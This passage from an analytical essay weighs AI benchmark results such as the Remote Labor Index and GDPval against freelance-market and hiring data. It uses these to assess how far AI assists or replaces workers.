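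The index's mix of work also limits what its low scores can show. An employer who wants a market analysis learns little from an agent's failure to animate an earbud. Such failures show that AI can't do everything people do on a computer, but they don't show that AI's scores for reports and spreadsheets are inflated. Epoch AI's tests are better evidence of inflated scores, because AI failed there on work much closer to an ordinary office job.

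A failed project may also contain useful parts. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. After more feedback, the model produced a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick thinks the site would have taken people months to make.

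An evaluator who saw only the first version would probably have failed it, since the brief asked for fun. Each correction took the AI minutes, but it noticed none of the problems, so the result depended on Mollick pointing them out. He also chose the task and judged the result, and one success is not enough to tell how often a failed first attempt is worth correcting. Some of the failed attempts in the index, such as the empty files, were clearly not worth correcting.

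The top score on the Remote Labor Index is now 15.8%, so "near zero" is no longer an accurate description. Foundation's Edge was still citing 2.5% as the best result four months after the Center for AI Safety had published the higher score. Because scores rose sixfold between agents a year apart, the index is poor evidence of a lasting limit on AI. GPT-5.5's very different results on the index and GDPval are still good evidence that success on one test may not carry over to another.

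### Assistance with tasks and replacement on projects

Mazeika and colleagues write that GDPval's findings indicate "significant potential for augmentation", meaning that AI could help people work better or faster, but can't show whether AI could automate a project from start to finish. On this account, both scores can be right because AI can already assist with many tasks but can replace people on few projects.

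This removes the apparent contradiction, but GDPval doesn't measure assistance, because the model works alone, as an agent does on the Remote Labor Index. To measure assistance, researchers would have to give AI to some professionals, withhold it from others and compare their work. OpenAI's estimates of the time experts could save come from a formula, not from such an experiment.

GDPval's tasks and the Remote Labor Index's projects aren't clearly different in size either. The average GDPval task takes $361 worth of an expert's time, while the median project on the index cost $200. A client could post many of GDPval's tasks on Upwork as complete jobs, and an AI that did them acceptably would replace a freelancer.

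The same use of AI can assist one person and replace another. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer $50 for a blog post may now write it with ChatGPT in ten minutes, which helps the owner but takes the job away from the freelancer.

The distinction explains how the two scores can coexist, but it leaves a narrower dispute over how useful the assistance is. If AI helps so much, most of Bloom's executives should have noticed more of that help. One possible explanation is diffusion lag, in which their employees haven't learned to use AI. Another is measurement error, in which the assistance is worth less than GDPval suggests. "Assistance only" also describes the agents of 2025 better than later ones, since Fable 5 completed 38 projects without a person's help.

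### Work that falls short of the threshold

Hong and colleagues explain the small economic effects without relying on slow organisations. The best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements, but "65% isn't sufficient" because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. Once AI meets the full standard for a task, people hand the task over. Epoch has already partly automated its basic charts for this reason, and Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact as AI meets the full standard for other tasks.

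This is a kind of measurement error, since a partial-credit score overstates how much of the work anyone can use. But those who make the argument expect large effects later, which sceptics of AI usually don't. The effects could stay small for some time even after tasks begin to cross. If AI takes over a share s of a worker's time and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks, then

output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − s), relative to working without AI

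Suppose a job consists of 12 equally long tasks. Handing one to AI raises output by 9%, handing over six doubles it, and handing over 11 multiplies it by 12. The early gains would be hard to see in a company's accounts, although each task has the same value to begin with. The calculation assumes that the AI's work needs no checking and that the company can use all the extra output.

The argument is weaker where work below the standard still saves time. By OpenAI's formula, GPT-5 breaks even at a success rate of about 28%, so an employer can gain from an AI that fails most of the time. The standard also depends on the use. Mollick had Fable 5.2 write a research paper on company registration fees. The 182-page result was not publishable in a journal, but Mollick had spent less than an hour on what he thinks would have taken people months. No human had fully checked the paper, and doing so could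 use up much of the time saved.

The threshold argument also explains GDPval's results less well than Epoch's. GDPval's experts compare whole deliverables, so GPT-5.5's 84.9% is not an average of partly finished reports. If AI's work on such tasks is usually as good as a professional's, most of it should already be over the threshold. The parts of the job that GDPval leaves out, or diffusion lag, would then have to explain why so little economic effect has followed.

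How quickly employers hand a task to AI once it crosses the threshold would help separate the explanations. If they do so within weeks, the missing ability was the obstacle, but if they take years, diffusion lag is a better explanation. Epoch's charts are one example of such a handover, but an institute that studies AI will probably adopt it sooner than most employers.

### What OpenAI and Upwork found

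Freelance markets come closest to a market test of these explanations. Clients can choose between AI and a person for each job, usually without first reorganising a company, so any delay in adopting AI should be short.

*Work at the Frontier*, published by OpenAI and Upwork on 10 November 2026, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do, and follows how demand on Upwork has shifted as AI use has grown. Requests for AI have spread to more types of job, and some clients now combine tasks that they used to post separately or not at all. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main results on prices and hours, which compare AI-related jobs with others after adjusting for type of work and month.

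| Measure | AI-related jobs compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price postings | about 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% more |

AI-related jobs seem to be larger but not much better paid per hour. If clients set fixed prices by multiplying hours by the usual rate, a 52% higher budget at a 1.5% higher rate would mean about 50% more work. That is fairly close to the 41% from the hourly contracts, although the figures come from different samples.

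OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in the idea that AI creates work for people, because OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. They are also business partners. Upwork's marketplace is available inside ChatGPT, according to HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT*, and they offer AI training and certificates to freelancers. A customer story on OpenAI's website, *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development*, calls Upwork an "OpenAI shop".

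The 1.5% figure is less flattering than one might expect from such a partnership. In July, Upwork had announced that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The 34% figure measures earnings, while the 1.5% figure measures posted rates. Still, the comparison within the same type of work suggests that much of the 34% may arise because AI work is concentrated in better-paid fields.

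The study supports the claim that clients want people who can work with AI, but it cannot show why. A company may hire someone to build AI into its customer service because reorganising takes skilled labour, which fits diffusion lag, or because the AI can't do the job alone, which fits measurement error. The comparison of prices and hours also covers only jobs that clients posted, so it misses any they gave to AI instead. To check AI's usefulness directly, researchers would need to ask clients what they did with the jobs they stopped posting and whether the results satisfied them.

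The analysis of prices and hours also can't test the effect of Fable 5, which scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The data ends in April 2026, and Anthropic released the model in June.

### What clients stopped buying

Other studies look at lost demand. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) describes one by researchers at Imperial College London, Harvard Business School and the German Institute for Economic Research, who examined nearly two million job postings and found that demand for freelance writing fell by roughly 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *Winners and losers of generative AI*, a journal article, divides freelance postings into 116 skill groups. Demand for skills that AI could substitute for, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the expected trend, while demand for other skills grew.

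Demand for writing fell so quickly that neither explanation fits well. Clients adopted the models within months, so diffusion lag was short where switching was easy. The models were also useful enough to change what clients bought, although they would have done poorly on GDPval, where the later GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of comparisons. Many clients who used to pay for cheap writing apparently didn't need professional quality. This market differs from GDPval's seven-hour tasks, but it shows that models with a low win rate can still have a large effect on demand.

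Clients also seem to care more about price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7%. Education, work history and client ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If AI can supply middling work, or help weaker freelancers produce it, a client has less reason to pay extra for experience.

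Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* compares kinds of work in Poland, using almost 125,000 contracts on the platform Useme in the year to September 2026.

| Service | Number of contracts | Median contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriting | down 12% | up over 22% |
| Translation | down 14% | – |
| Graphics | up 4% | up 18% |
| Video production | up by more than two-thirds | – |

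Contracts fell in text work, which the Remote Labor Index almost entirely leaves out, and rose in graphics and video, where the agents it tests often fail. This fits the view that AI's usefulness depends heavily on the kind of work. The growth in video also fits the idea that AI is assisting workers, because it speeds up editing and nearly one in ten video job postings now asks for skills in generating images or video with AI. But these are simple year-over-year changes, and fashion or the wider economy could have caused some of them.

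Rising contract values also need careful interpretation, because the average rises when buyers of small jobs leave, even if nobody who stays spends more. According to IT Business Net, annual spending per buyer on Fiverr, another freelance platform, rose by 12.9% to $373, while the number of active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million. Total spending therefore fell by about 18%.

Falling demand may have causes other than AI. Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expects faster automation. But PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google's search engine were also sending the platform fewer new clients. Upwork's statements to investors about losing work to AI are still fairly credible, since they hurt its share price.

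Outside freelancing, the evidence comes mostly from hiring. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on French job vacancies tracked by the insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. By the third quarter of 2026, vacancy growth since ChatGPT's launch was 12.4% lower for each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, compared with other occupations in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. In France, the shortfall was similar for beginners and experienced workers, although Transformer had warned in 2025 that companies might stop hiring beginners if AI took over their routine tasks.

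These results don't prove that AI caused the shortfall. If it did, companies may be responding to AI in a way that Bloom's survey would largely miss. A firm can reduce its demand for labour by delaying hiring or not replacing people who leave, long before its executives report a measurable gain in productivity.
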